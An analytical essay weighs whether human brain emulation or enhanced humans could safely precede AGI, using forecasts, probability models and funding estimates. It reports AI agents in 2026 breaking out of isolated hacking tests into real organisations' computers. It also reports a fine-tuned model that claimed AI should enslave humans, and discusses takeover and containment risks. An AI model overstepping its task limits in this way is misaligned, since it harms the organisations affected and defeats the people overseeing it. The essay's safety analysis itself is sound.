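The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that most of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the implied chance of it happening by 2050 is only about 40%. But the panel answered months before METR's report, and the institute thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

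Definitions explain some of the remaining disagreement. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. Yet a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. Rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The change over time is more informative, because the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date from a survey the year before.

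### Dates for emulation

Schons calls his date optimistic, and his errors mostly make it too early. If the human emulation slips by 20 to 50 years, it arrives between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. An older median estimate of 2064 falls between his date and that range. His date is for a generic brain built from many people's data, without any particular person's memories or personality. The 2026 memo on the feasibility of emulation accepts the date but interprets it as the date for a model with fixed synapses.

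Emulating a human brain even by the late 2040s would require a great deal of luck. If the mouse connectome takes another 10 to 15 years, as the McGovern Institute reports, researchers would then have about a decade to map a human brain and learn how its synapses change. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a vaguer estimate, that human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

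Eon Systems is far more optimistic and expects to simulate an entire mouse connectome within two years, according to Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading*. Researchers have not yet mapped a whole mouse connectome, and the cubic millimetre they have mapped took nine years.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts about "digital minds", meaning computers capable of subjective experience, rather than about emulation specifically. The median estimates were a 20% chance of a digital mind by 2030, a 50% chance by 2050, and a 27.5% chance that the first would arrive before AGI. When asked which kind would come first, the experts gave median probabilities of 50% for machine-learning systems, 15% for brain simulations, 10% for other designs, and 20% for no digital minds ever.

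AGI without experiences could exist for decades before a brain simulation became the first digital mind, so the 15% is not the chance that emulation arrives before AGI. If the kinds of digital mind occur in the same proportions among those that arrive before AGI as they do overall, brain simulations would make up a fifth of the 27.5%, or about 5.5%. That is probably too high, because a digital mind that arrives before AGI has to arrive fairly soon, which favours machine learning. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably has too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

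### A worked race

A simple model shows how much the order depends on the dates. Suppose the two arrival dates are independent and each follows a bell curve. AGI's curve has its centre at year A and standard deviation a, and emulation's has its centre at year E and standard deviation e. Then:

chance that emulation comes first = Φ((A − E) ÷ √(a² + e²))

If AGI is expected in 2032 with a standard deviation of 8 years, and emulation in 2064 with a standard deviation of 20 years, the expected gap is 32 years. Treating the two dates as independent and normally distributed, the gap has a standard deviation of √(64 + 400), or about 21.5 years. Emulation arrives first only if the gap falls at least 1.5 standard deviations below its expected value, which has a probability of about 7%.

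| AGI | Emulation | Chance that emulation comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 2032, give or take 8 years | 2064, give or take 20 | 7% |
| 2050, give or take 15 | 2064, give or take 20 | 29% |
| 2032, give or take 8 | 2048, give or take 20 | 23% |
| 2050, give or take 15 | 2048, give or take 20 | 53% |

The AGI dates are close to those of Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, but the spreads are guesses. The last two rows overstate emulation's chances of arriving first because they treat Schons's optimistic date as the middle of the range. Still, dismissing emulation is unreasonable for a reader who trusts the institute's panel, though fairly reasonable for one who trusts Metaculus.

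Bell curves also assign some probability to implausible dates. The one centred on 2032 gives about a one-in-four chance that AGI arrived before 2027. Removing every date before 2027 from both curves hardly changes the first two results, which become 6% and 28%. More seriously, the emulation curve gives a 4 or 5% chance of a human emulation by 2030, when there probably won't even be a mouse connectome. So if the first row's AGI date is about right, the true chance of emulation arriving first is lower than the figure in that row.

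### Why the dates are not independent

Better chips and faster economic growth would help both AGI and emulation, and a war that destroyed chip factories would delay both. If emulation tends to come early when AGI does, it has less chance of arriving first. With a correlation of 0.5 between their arrival dates, the 7% falls to about 3% and the 29% to about 22%.

Progress on emulation could also bring AGI forward, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues. If so, AGI would come earlier in the same futures where brain research goes unusually well. A ban on AI, by contrast, would delay AGI while leaving most neuroscience alone.

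The biggest dependence between the two routes is AGI's effect on emulation. If AGI arrived in 2032, it could start on brain research immediately, and emulation could then arrive before 2064. AGI would still come first, but the gap could shrink from decades to a few years.

### What AI can speed up

AI already does some of the slowest work in brain mapping. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million working years. Software as capable as a person could remove nearly all of that human labour. It could also design experiments, fit models to recordings, and replace some measurements with simulation. The feasibility memo estimates that simulating a synapse in molecular detail now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as measuring one, but better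 algorithms could narrow the gap.

Biotechnology also benefits from AI. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which used to take months or years of laboratory work to determine. In 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing, reported that a language model had redesigned two of the proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. The redesigned proteins produced markers of this change over 50 times as strong as the natural versions did. The result comes from the companies themselves, but it improves the first step in making lab-grown eggs.

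Schons expects AI to help enormously in places and doubts that the gains will multiply, because emulation depends on dozens of steps in sequence. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the main barrier as a lack of good experimental data, which somebody has to collect from real tissue and live animals. Several of those steps take a fixed time:

- A block of brain tissue spends four or five days in the gels and stains of expansion microscopy. More equipment lets laboratories process more blocks at once, but preparing a whole brain still takes several weeks.
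- Neurons grown from stem cells need one to three months to mature before anyone can test how their synapses change.
- To check whether an emulated mouse remembers something after two months, researchers need real mice that have lived through the same two months.
- An enhanced child still has to grow up, however quickly AI finds the right genes.

### The delay between AGI and emulation

The feasibility memo estimates that human emulation would take about a year or more after AGI. It assumes that the AI soon becomes superintelligent, so planning and analysis take almost no time, and then adds up the time the physical work would take.

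| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Learn how neurons and synapses change | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan mice, emulate them and compare behaviour | 2 to 4 months |
| Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

Each step needs the results of the one before, so together they take between 7 and 20 months. The first requires at least two batches of neurons, one to derive the rules and another to check them. The mice come before the human because scanning destroys the brain, so researchers couldn't go back and look if they later discovered that they had failed to stain for an important protein. The memo describes six months as possible if nearly everything works the first time and somebody spends about $10 billion on equipment, but more than a year as realistic. A careful project might also emulate monkeys before risking a person.

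Even a year looks more like a minimum than a forecast. A three-month scan would need about 64,000 microscopes, and someone would first have to build nearly all of them. A donor would have to agree to die for the scan, or at least to let researchers have their brain as soon as they died. Testing would also be slow, because checking whether an emulated person stays sane for a simulated year would take over ten weeks at the memo's top speed of five times real time.

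The memo gives reasons to doubt that a superintelligent AI would invent a faster scanner. The information sits in features about 15 nanometres wide throughout 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, and no known method can read them in a living brain. X-rays might remove the need for slicing. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* cites Logan Collins's estimate that a particle accelerator could scan a human brain in about a year and a mouse brain in a few hours. The X-ray methods demonstrated so far would take millions of years, so his estimate depends on enormous improvements. Even with them, the scan wouldn't be much faster than one using thousands of microscopes.

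### What would reverse the order

A halt to AI development could let emulation come first, but if AGI would otherwise arrive in 2032, the halt would have to last about 15 years based on Schons's optimistic date for emulation, or over 30 based on the 2064 estimate. By then the first people born through iterated embryo selection might also be starting research, so emulation would have a competitor.

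Most current proposals are much more modest. *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI suggested tracking how well each company's models predict text in pretraining, as a way to pace the industry. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which could lead to a long halt if governments kept to it.

There are few published estimates of the probability of a halt. The memo gives about a 1% chance to a future in which the world agrees to a moratorium and emulations are useful for safety. The chance of a long moratorium alone should be higher, but nothing in current politics suggests that it is large. A 5% chance of a 40-year halt would raise the 7% in the worked example of the race to about 10%.

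A stall in current AI methods is more likely than a decades-long halt. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead gave a 20% chance that even an automated coder would not exist by 2035, though he has since moved to earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply roughly a 60% chance that its experts won't agree by 2050 that AGI exists. But a stall in language models would not stop AI research, because laboratories could spend their money on other designs. Emulation researchers would still lack most of the data they need. For another route to arrive first, AI progress would have to stall for decades, not just a few years.

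Emulation would come sooner if neuroscience were funded on the scale of AI. Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and expects a human one to cost tens of billions, which the largest technology companies could easily afford. According to the memo, hundreds of billions would meaningfully change the dates, but such spending is unlikely before AGI. Some of Caviola and Saad's experts were also pessimistic about funding, because the Human Brain Project and similar efforts had failed to deliver and investors preferred AI products that already work. Even if the money came, much of it might first produce brain-derived AI, which Flourish is trying to build.

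The chance that human emulation arrives before AGI therefore seems to be a few percent. Most of that chance comes from futures in which AI development stops or stalls for decades while governments fund brain research. The first emulation would probably not be transformative AI when it arrived, because running it would cost far more than employing the person it copied.

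## Which route is safer

An accurate emulation of a sane and decent person would probably be safer than AGI built with today's methods. But trying to make one may not be the safer choice, because the project could stall halfway and leave AI companies with new methods to exploit. Even if it succeeded, somebody would probably still build de novo AI.

### The case for emulation first

People who worried about AI early on tended to favor emulation. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer start to AGI. The participants were not a random sample, but there are good arguments for their view, and Eth makes most of them.

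One argument that copying a person is safer is that the copy would already have human values. An AI built from scratch has to be given goals, and Eth doubted that anyone could explain fairness or happiness precisely enough for a machine to pursue it. Most people can't define fairness precisely, but they recognise a rigged competition and dislike it. An accurate copy would do the same without its makers having to define fairness.

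People also have long experience of judging one another. Psychiatrists know many signs of a dangerous character, and a project could study its candidate for years before the scan. After the scan, the project could give the emulation a difficult test, then restart it from the same saved state and try a different test. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, adds that people could prepare more of the safety measures in advance because emulations would be relatively familiar.

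Eth also expects an emulation to improve itself more slowly than a de novo AI, because the brain evolved with a tangled structure that is hard to modify. People would therefore have more time to notice trouble and stop it. He points out that the world already had 7 billion beings with human-level intelligence and none had taken it over.

Bostrom was less convinced. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, lists his replies. People know roughly how humans behave, but not how a modified emulation would. Copying somebody's values may require a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to do a job. Slower improvement might make emulations easier to control, but it also makes competition between several powerful groups more likely, which he thought was bad.

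Eth's comparison with 7 billion ordinary people also leaves out copying. Unlike a human, an emulation could be copied into a thousand loyal duplicates. At first, though, that many copies would cost too much. If each emulation needs 20,000 chips, the estimate in the feasibility memo, the largest data centre Epoch AI knows of could run about 75. At five times real time, they would do as much thinking as 375 people, which is too few to conquer the world by numbers alone. After ten years of chips improving at 1.49x a year, the same money would pay for about 4,000 emulations, so Eth's reassurance applies mainly to the early years.

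### Eth's J-shaped curve

Eth graphed how safe an AI is likely to be against how closely it resembles a human brain. As the resemblance increases, the AI becomes messier and harder to align with any chosen set of values. But an AI that resembles a brain very closely also acquires human values such as compassion. Together, these two effects produce a J-shaped curve, with safety falling at first and then rising steeply.

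| Kind of AI | Can its makers understand it? | Does it start with human values? | Place on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| De novo AI | Possibly, if they design it from clear principles | No | Left end, fairly safe |
| Brain-derived AI | Poorly | Few, if any | Bottom, least safe |
| Emulation of a generic human brain | Poorly | Perhaps many | On the way up |
| Emulation of a particular person | Poorly | Yes, that person's | Right end, safest |

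Eth took the low ranking of brain-derived AI from Bostrom. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) compared its makers to a student who copies a classmate's exam answers and so can get the right result with little understanding. He preferred an AI worked out from mathematical principles, because its programmers would have to know what they were doing and might even prove theorems about how it would behave as it became more intelligent. Eth ranks emulation as safer than de novo AI, while Bostrom seems to lean the other way.

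The graph has no units or data, so it only illustrates an argument. The argument for the dip is sound, because a developer could copy the brain's method of learning without the innate drives that make people care about each other. The dip's width matters as much as its depth. If human values appear only when a copy is almost perfect, emulation researchers will spend most of their time producing systems near the bottom.

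The first human emulation may not belong at the right end either. If it is the generic brain that Schons expects, the project could not interview the original person beforehand or compare the copy with them afterwards. It would then lose much of the advantage psychiatry is supposed to give it.

### Where language models fit

When Eth published his curve in 2017, safety researchers mostly imagined de novo AI as a machine that pursued whatever goal its programmers wrote down. Language models are less safe than such a machine in one way and safer in another.

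Today's large models are less safe because their makers don't understand them in the way Bostrom wanted. He objected to AI made by brute computation for the same reason he objected to brain-derived AI, and these models are much closer to brute computation than to mathematics. By his reasoning, they belong well down the left side of the curve.

But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including arguments about what is fair and descriptions of kindness and cruelty. They can apply these ideas to new cases without anyone defining them, so the task that Eth thought nearly impossible has become much easier. Developers still have to make the model act on what it has learned. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to selected questions unrelated to code about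 a fifth of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans.

Language models are also easier to inspect than living brains. Researchers can read every number in a model, repeat a conversation exactly, and change one part to see what happens. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found patterns inside a model that corresponded to ideas such as deception, and altered the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. An emulation is also software, so researchers could study it in the same ways. But they have studied language models for years and have never had a human emulation to study, and experiments on an emulated person might be cruel.

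Emulation's safety advantage over de novo AI is therefore smaller than it appeared in 2017. Some advantage probably remains, because a good person's values, unlike a language model's, have been tested over a lifetime.

### Evidence from 2026

Events in 2026 gave good reason not to rely on a model's learned values. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests that should have stayed isolated. System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, described models that, without safeguards, could give skilled attackers substantial help. Companies paused some training and delayed some releases in response.

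The agents were taking part in hacking tests. The incidents show that a capable system can ignore the limits of its task while pursuing it, and that a company can fail to contain such a system, but they don't show that the agents wanted to hurt anyone. The same failure would be much worse in a system that people could no longer switch off. People did notice, investigate and stop the agents, which is somewhat encouraging, though sometimes only after the agents had done damage.

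None of this translates directly into a probability of catastrophe. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* collects several older estimates of the risk from AI. Forecasters with exceptional records put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts in the same tournament put it at 3%. A December 2024 survey of AI researchers put the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, with no date specified. The 2026 incidents are a reason to raise such estimates, but the groups disagree too widely for the incidents to show which is right. Nobody has a comparable record for human emulations, so their apparent safety rests entirely on argument.

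### Errors that change a person's character

Eth thinks small mistakes in an emulation might be harmless because the brain tolerates small disturbances. The brain does tolerate scattered damage, since people lose neurons as they age and mostly remain themselves, but an emulation's mistakes would often be systematic. If researchers misunderstood how one type of synapse responds to dopamine, they would repeat the mistake at every synapse of that type.

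Changes in brain chemistry can alter behavior without rewiring the brain. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found problems such as compulsive gambling or buying in 17% of those taking drugs that imitate dopamine, compared with 7% of the others. An emulation with a perfect connectome and a similar chemical error could be intelligent and articulate but reckless with other people's safety.

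*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that humane behaviour probably depends on many features of the brain, and that a project could copy most of them correctly and still produce an unsafe emulation. If there are 20 such features and researchers have a 97% chance of copying each one well enough, the chance that they get all 20 right is 0.97^20, or about 54%. Testing would catch some of the failures, but charming and dishonest people often pass such tests, and a charming and dishonest emulation might too.

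Even a perfect copy of a brain might change once it started running. Mineault and colleagues point out that identical twins can lead very different lives, so the same brain with different experiences could behave in unintended ways. An emulation's experiences would be very strange. If it ran at five times real time, a friend who took ten seconds to answer a question would seem to take 50. The emulation might have no proper body, would depend on its owners to keep existing, and might know that they expected it to save the world.

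Deliberate changes are riskier still. An emulation that wanted to become more intelligent could alter its own brain, and Eth expects it to avoid changes that would turn it into somebody it didn't want to be. But after a small unnoticed change in its values, it would judge the next alteration by the new values. If each of 50 alterations had a 1% chance of causing unnoticed harm, the chance of at least one such harm would be about 39%. A careful project would keep the unaltered original and ask it to judge every new version, though the original might not understand a much more intelligent successor.

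Resetting an emulation to an earlier state would also limit the drift, but may be morally wrong. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that AI development should avoid both creating unaligned systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. These aims conflict most obviously in emulations. Running a thousand tests on copies of a person without their consent, and deleting the copies that fail, would be an atrocity if the copies were conscious.

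### Copies chosen for profit or obedience

Eth expects the first emulated people to be more ethical than average, because the public would probably debate who should be copied and prefer good candidates. But the scan destroys the brain, so volunteers may be unusually willing to take risks, and whoever pays for the project will have a large say in who is chosen. Mineault and colleagues add that even choosing an admired figure such as Gandhi would raise hard questions about values and identity.

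Once emulations became cheap, companies would have strong reasons to copy whoever made the most money. Eth takes this idea from the economist Robin Hanson, whose 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which emulations do nearly all the work. Hanson expects them to be smarter, more patient and more law-abiding than most people today, which should help with AI safety. But their economy would also be far more competitive, and companies might treat careful safety work as a luxury.

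Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how competition could change which emulations exist:

1. A company saves an emulation's state when it is well rested and working at its best.
2. For each short job, the company starts a fresh copy from that state and deletes it when the job is done.
3. Copies that accept deletion produce more for the same computing cost than copies that want to go on living.
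4. Owners make more copies until wages fall to the price of the computing, and emulations that insist on surviving can no longer afford to run.

If two groups of emulations started with equal numbers and one grew just 5% faster each week, it would make up about 93% of the total after a year. Shulman thinks companies would also feel forced to alter emulations in ways that raised productivity but risked insanity or changed values. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers a similar decline under the heading "The Mindless Outsourcers". Happiness, humour and even consciousness could disappear from a population of emulations if these traits didn't help to pay for computing.

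Governments could select for obedience instead. Shulman describes an army, police force and bureaucracy staffed by copies of one trusted person. The government replaces each copy before its opinions can change. There could be one watcher for every resident, and dictators would have much less reason to worry that their soldiers might refuse an order. The method isn't harmful in itself, since it could also protect a democratic constitution or let rival countries inspect each other's laboratories. But it would make whoever controlled the first large group of emulations extremely powerful, and that power might soon corrupt even a decent person.

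Somebody might also steal an emulation. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that open research makes emulation safer if people can keep the computers secure, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour openness, but the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make that conclusion harder to accept.

Most of these dangers would arrive after the first emulation. On the memo's figures, emulations might take 9 to 13 years to become as cheap as human professionals. A responsible government could use that time to pass laws about copying. If de novo AI arrived in that period, Hanson's economy might never develop.

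### Bostrom's two transitions

If emulation came first, de novo AI would probably follow. A de novo AI doesn't have to keep the brain's structure, so the most advanced version should eventually be more powerful than any emulation, and somebody would want to build it. Bostrom concluded that a world that develops emulation first has to survive two dangerous transitions, one to emulation and another to de novo AI. If de novo AI came first, the world would have to survive only the transition to de novo AI, because a powerful and well-aligned AI could manage the arrival of emulation later.

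The comparison depends on three probabilities of catastrophe:

- a is the risk from de novo AI if today's humans build it;
- e is the risk from the emulation stage;
- b is the risk from de novo AI that people build later with help from emulations, provided the emulation stage goes well.

Emulation first is safer if

(1 − e)(1 − b) > 1 − a

Suppose a is 0.20 and emulations' help reduces the risk to b = 0.12. If e is 0.05, the chance of surviving the emulation-first route is 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.836, compared with 0.80 for going straight to de novo AI. If e is 0.10, the chance falls to 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792, and emulation first is slightly worse. The two routes are equally safe when e is about 0.09.

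The less dangerous someone thinks AI is, the safer the emulation stage has to be for them to prefer that route. Every row of the table uses the example's assumption that emulations reduce the risk from de novo AI by two-fifths. The first three values of a are the estimates that Globaia collected, although the first two count only extinction and the model could include other catastrophes.

| Risk of de novo AI built by today's humans (a) | Risk with emulations' help (b) | Largest emulation risk worth taking (e) |
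|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.23% | 0.15% |
| 3% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 6% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 12% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 30% | 28.6% |

This agrees with Bostrom's view, in *Superintelligence 27*, that promoting emulation makes more sense for people who are pessimistic about humans learning to control AI. An optimist has little to gain from it. Emulations would be an entirely new kind of person that their owners could copy and alter, and it would be hard to keep the risk from them below 1%.

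The answer then depends on how far emulations would reduce b. Salamon's best argument is that they would give researchers more time to work on safety. If the leading AI project had a four-year lead, as the United States had with the atomic bomb, and could run emulations at a thousand times human speed, its emulated researchers would experience 4,000 years. At the memo's limit of five times real time, they would experience 20. That would still be very valuable, but a single large data centre could provide it for only about 75 emulations, and they would have to wait for every experiment on a large model, since those would still run at ordinary speed.

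Bostrom gave other reasons to think the second transition would be safer than a first one. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so new AI would be less of a shock and would have less of an advantage in ability over those controlling it. Emulations could also watch AI systems more closely than humans can. But copies of one person have the same blind spots. If each overseer misses a fault 10% of the time, three independent overseers would all miss it in only one case in a thousand, while three copies of the same overseer might all miss it almost 10% of the time.

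Eth suggests that fast emulations could also give an AI more examples of human judgment to learn from. This argument was more persuasive before language models learned from most of the public internet. A company would also do better to hire people than to pay $8,000 for an hour of an emulation's thought.

*First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes using imperfect uploads and enhanced humans, together with narrow AI, as an "AI nanny" (Goertzel's term) to guard against dangerous AI. Because this guard would not be superintelligent, nobody would have to control a superintelligence in order to prevent one. The guard might delay the second transition until people were ready, but if it were strong enough to stop everyone else's AI research, it would have much of the power that makes emulations frightening.

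A reduction from 0.20 to 0.12 therefore seems possible if emulations are trustworthy and have years to work, but optimistic if there are only a few dozen of them and another company is a year behind. With b = 0.16, emulation first would be safer only if e were below about 5%.

### If the attempt produces brain-derived AI

The calculation so far assumes that the emulation project succeeds. Partial emulations would probably spread to AI companies before then, so an attempt could produce brain-derived AI instead. Suppose that the attempt succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise leads to brain-derived AI with a 0.30 risk of catastrophe. Even with e at the favourable value of 0.05, the chance of survival is

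0.30 × 0.836 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.74

That is clearly worse than the 0.80 for de novo AI. The attempt would have to succeed about 74% of the time to be worthwhile on these numbers.

In practice, many failed attempts would have no effect on which AI came first, because de novo AI would arrive before anybody could use the results. Let p be the chance that a programme causes emulation to come first, and q the chance that it causes brain-derived AI to come first. Then the programme changes the chance of survival by

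0.036p − 0.10q

A programme to promote brain emulation improves the chance of survival only if it raises the chance of emulation coming first (by p) more than about 2.8 times as much as it raises the chance of brain-derived AI coming first (by q). Raising the chance of emulation coming first by three percentage points would be a great achievement, but it would improve the chance of survival by about one in a thousand. A rise of 1.1 percentage points in the chance of brain-derived AI coming first would cancel that benefit. Because a partial copy of a brain is easier to make than a whole one, it seems unlikely that p would be nearly three times q.

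The 0.30 estimate may be too high. If today's models are already about as poorly understood as a brain-derived AI would be, switching to brain-derived AI might raise the risk only from 0.20 to 0.22. With a 30% chance of success, survival would then be 0.797, still slightly lower than without the attempt. The case against attempting emulation therefore depends heavily on the depth of the dip in Eth's curve.

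Eth accepts the condition behind this arithmetic, and favours speeding up emulation only in ways that don't make brain-derived AI more likely to come first. The disagreement is over whether any such way exists, and it is doubtful that his own candidate, neural probes, qualifies.

### Enhanced humans as AI developers

Bostrom thought the most attractive path might be to make individuals smarter and institutions better before building superintelligence. Smarter people would also build AI sooner, but he thought a more competent generation would handle it better and that this would probably make up for the lost time.

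Enhancement has one advantage over emulation: its failures are more familiar. A person born after embryo selection has a normal human body, grows up in a family, and can't make copies of themselves. Partial success is also useful. A method that adds 5 IQ points instead of 15 still produces a slightly cleverer person, whereas an emulation that is one-third accurate is closer to a brain-derived AI.

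It is less clear that cleverer developers would be more careful. Keith Stanovich and colleagues have found that intelligence has very little to do with "myside bias", the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what one already believes. An AI company's staff are under great pressure to believe their own work is safe, so this bias is among the most important. Mineault and colleagues make the broader point that exceptional intelligence doesn't guarantee ethical behaviour.

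Every side of a race to build AGI could also hire enhanced people. Alignment may be more difficult than building AGI, in which case it would benefit more from extra intelligence. If so, enhancement would make the world safer even if the same people worked on both. But if the most capable graduates went to whichever company paid the most, much of the extra intelligence would go into making AI more powerful.

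Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, provide a useful way to think about this. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which failures must combine to cause an accident. A catastrophe requires all of the following:

- superintelligence from a self-improving AI is possible;
- somebody builds an AI capable of improving itself to that level;
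- attempts to contain it fail;
- its designers fail to make its goals safe;
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum use "enhancement" broadly, to include brain-computer interfaces and uploading. Enhancement could help people keep up with an AI and so prevent it from gaining control, but enhanced people might also create an unsafe AI themselves. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities. As an illustration, if enhancement halved the chance that containment fails but made it 20% more likely that somebody builds the AI, and nothing else changed, the overall risk would fall to 0.5 × 1.2, or 60% of what it was. If it reduced the chance of containment failure by only a tenth, the risk would rise by 8%.

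The technology would also create risks outside AI. IVF in the United States costs well over $10,000 a cycle before any screening, so wealthy families would benefit first, and they could use the method again in each generation. Public funding would reduce that inequality, but it would also give governments an interest in which children people have. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many because officials considered them mentally unfit. A modern programme could begin with voluntary screening and later pressure parents who refused, or select for obedience as well as intelligence. Some of the laboratory skills would transfer to weapons, since people who can edit cells cheaply and reliably are better placed to alter a virus.

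Waiting for enhanced people to grow up would be dangerous if other disasters could happen in the meantime. Suppose enhanced people would reduce the risk from de novo AI from 0.20 to 0.15, but waiting for them meant postponing AGI for 30 years, from 2032 until people born through iterated embryo selection could start work. The delay would be worthwhile only if the risk of some other catastrophe stayed below about 0.2% a year. As *Superintelligence 27* also mentions, anyone who cares mainly about people now alive has a further reason for speed, because advanced technology might save some of them. About 60 million people die each year, or 1.8 billion over a 30-year delay.

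Enhancement is therefore probably a safer route than emulation, but its main safety benefit depends on a pause in AGI development, which nobody has arranged. Without a pause, most of the earlier forecasts have AGI arriving while enhanced children born in the next few years are still at school, so today's adults will have to decide whether to build it.

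## Where additional money and talent should go

The safest route may not be the best one to fund, because a grant can either change which technology arrives first or make a technology safer when it arrives. If AGI will almost certainly come first, making it slightly safer can do more good than a large effort to speed up a safer technology that will probably still arrive too late.

If AGI is due around 2032 and emulation around 2064, with the same uncertainty as in the earlier worked race, bringing emulation forward by a year raises its chance of coming first by about 0.6 percentage points. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 83.6% when emulation comes first and 80% when AGI does, this raises the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 0.02 percentage points. Cutting the risk of catastrophe when AGI comes first from 20% to 19.9% would raise it by about 0.09 percentage points,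 because AGI comes first in 93% of cases.

The answer changes if both technologies are due around 2050. The extra year is then worth about six in ten thousand, and the improvement to AGI about five. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom likewise thought promoting emulation made more sense for people who expect it to arrive at about the same time as AI.

Researchers choosing a career face a similar calculation, but they must also account for the time training takes. A student who starts a neuroscience doctorate in 2027 will finish in about 2032, when Metaculus forecasters expect AGI. An experienced neuroscientist could contribute sooner, and might do more good in brain research than as a beginner in AI safety.

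### Speeding up good technologies and slowing down bad ones

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002. He thought people had little say over which technologies would eventually exist, but some influence over how fast and in what order they developed. He therefore argued that people should try to slow the dangerous ones, especially those that threaten human survival, and speed up those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For example, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers can build nanotechnological weapons, because a capability that has begun to spread is extremely hard to contain.

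The principle is hard to apply when the same research is both protective and dangerous. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Delaney, Guest and Williams point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) that this method began as a safety technique but also made models more helpful, which gave companies a better product to sell.

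Funding faster computing is also doubtful, because every route to transformative AI needs it. *Superintelligence 27* reports that Bostrom considered hardware progress bad on balance because it brings AI sooner, lets developers succeed with less understanding, and gives small, careless projects a better chance. A philanthropist who accepts this has no reason to subsidise chips, which already attract plenty of private money.

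Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* extends the principle to knowledge in general. It suggests that faster technology may do net harm, while social science and careful thought about which futures people want would benefit almost everyone. That is plausible, but institutions usually take decades to absorb such work, so the work suits people who expect AGI to arrive late.

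The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who co-founded MIRI, asked how many people have to cooperate for a strategy to work. A single well-funded team can speed up a technology, but slowing one down usually takes a majority, for example of voters or legislators, and stopping it takes nearly everyone. He considered it far easier to raise $100 million than to change global politics. On this view, a funder should usually look for something good to speed up.

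Stopping a technology is hard because every laboratory has to comply. If each of ten laboratories is 90% likely to respect a halt, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten respect it is about 35%. The laboratory that breaks the halt will also tend to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

Slowing AI may require fewer people to agree now than it would have in 2008. Two American companies lead the field, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips, so a few governments and companies could slow development of the most capable systems for a while. As chips and algorithms improve, more groups will be able to build such systems, so more people will have to agree.

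### A model of emulation funding

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates how much good a grant for emulation would do. The memo assumes that emulation helps only if AI becomes capable enough to do most of the research, governments then halt further AI development, and emulations arrive before the halt collapses.

The calculation starts with how much time a $100 million grant would save. If AGI is five years away, the memo estimates that the whole field will spend about $250 million before then. Its rough guess is that all this work would bring emulation forward by only one month, because AI would soon redo most of it better. The grant would be about 30% of the total, so it would save 0.3 months.

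Next, the memo asks whether those 0.3 months would matter. Suppose that the halt collapses at a constant rate h per month, emulation takes T months, and the grant saves Δ months. The grant makes a difference only if the halt collapses during the Δ months that it saved, which has a probability of about

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, which means that the halt lasts, on average, exactly as long as emulation takes. With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, the largest possible value is

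0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) = 0.9%

Other collapse rates give smaller values.

| Average length of the halt | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Added chance of success from the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1% |

The memo uses 0.3%, since the halt is unlikely to have exactly the length that makes the grant most valuable. It then gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety and, if so, a 10% chance that politics would permit a halt. Finally, it supposes that having emulations in time would cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points. The benefit of the $100 million is therefore

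0.3% × 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.0003%

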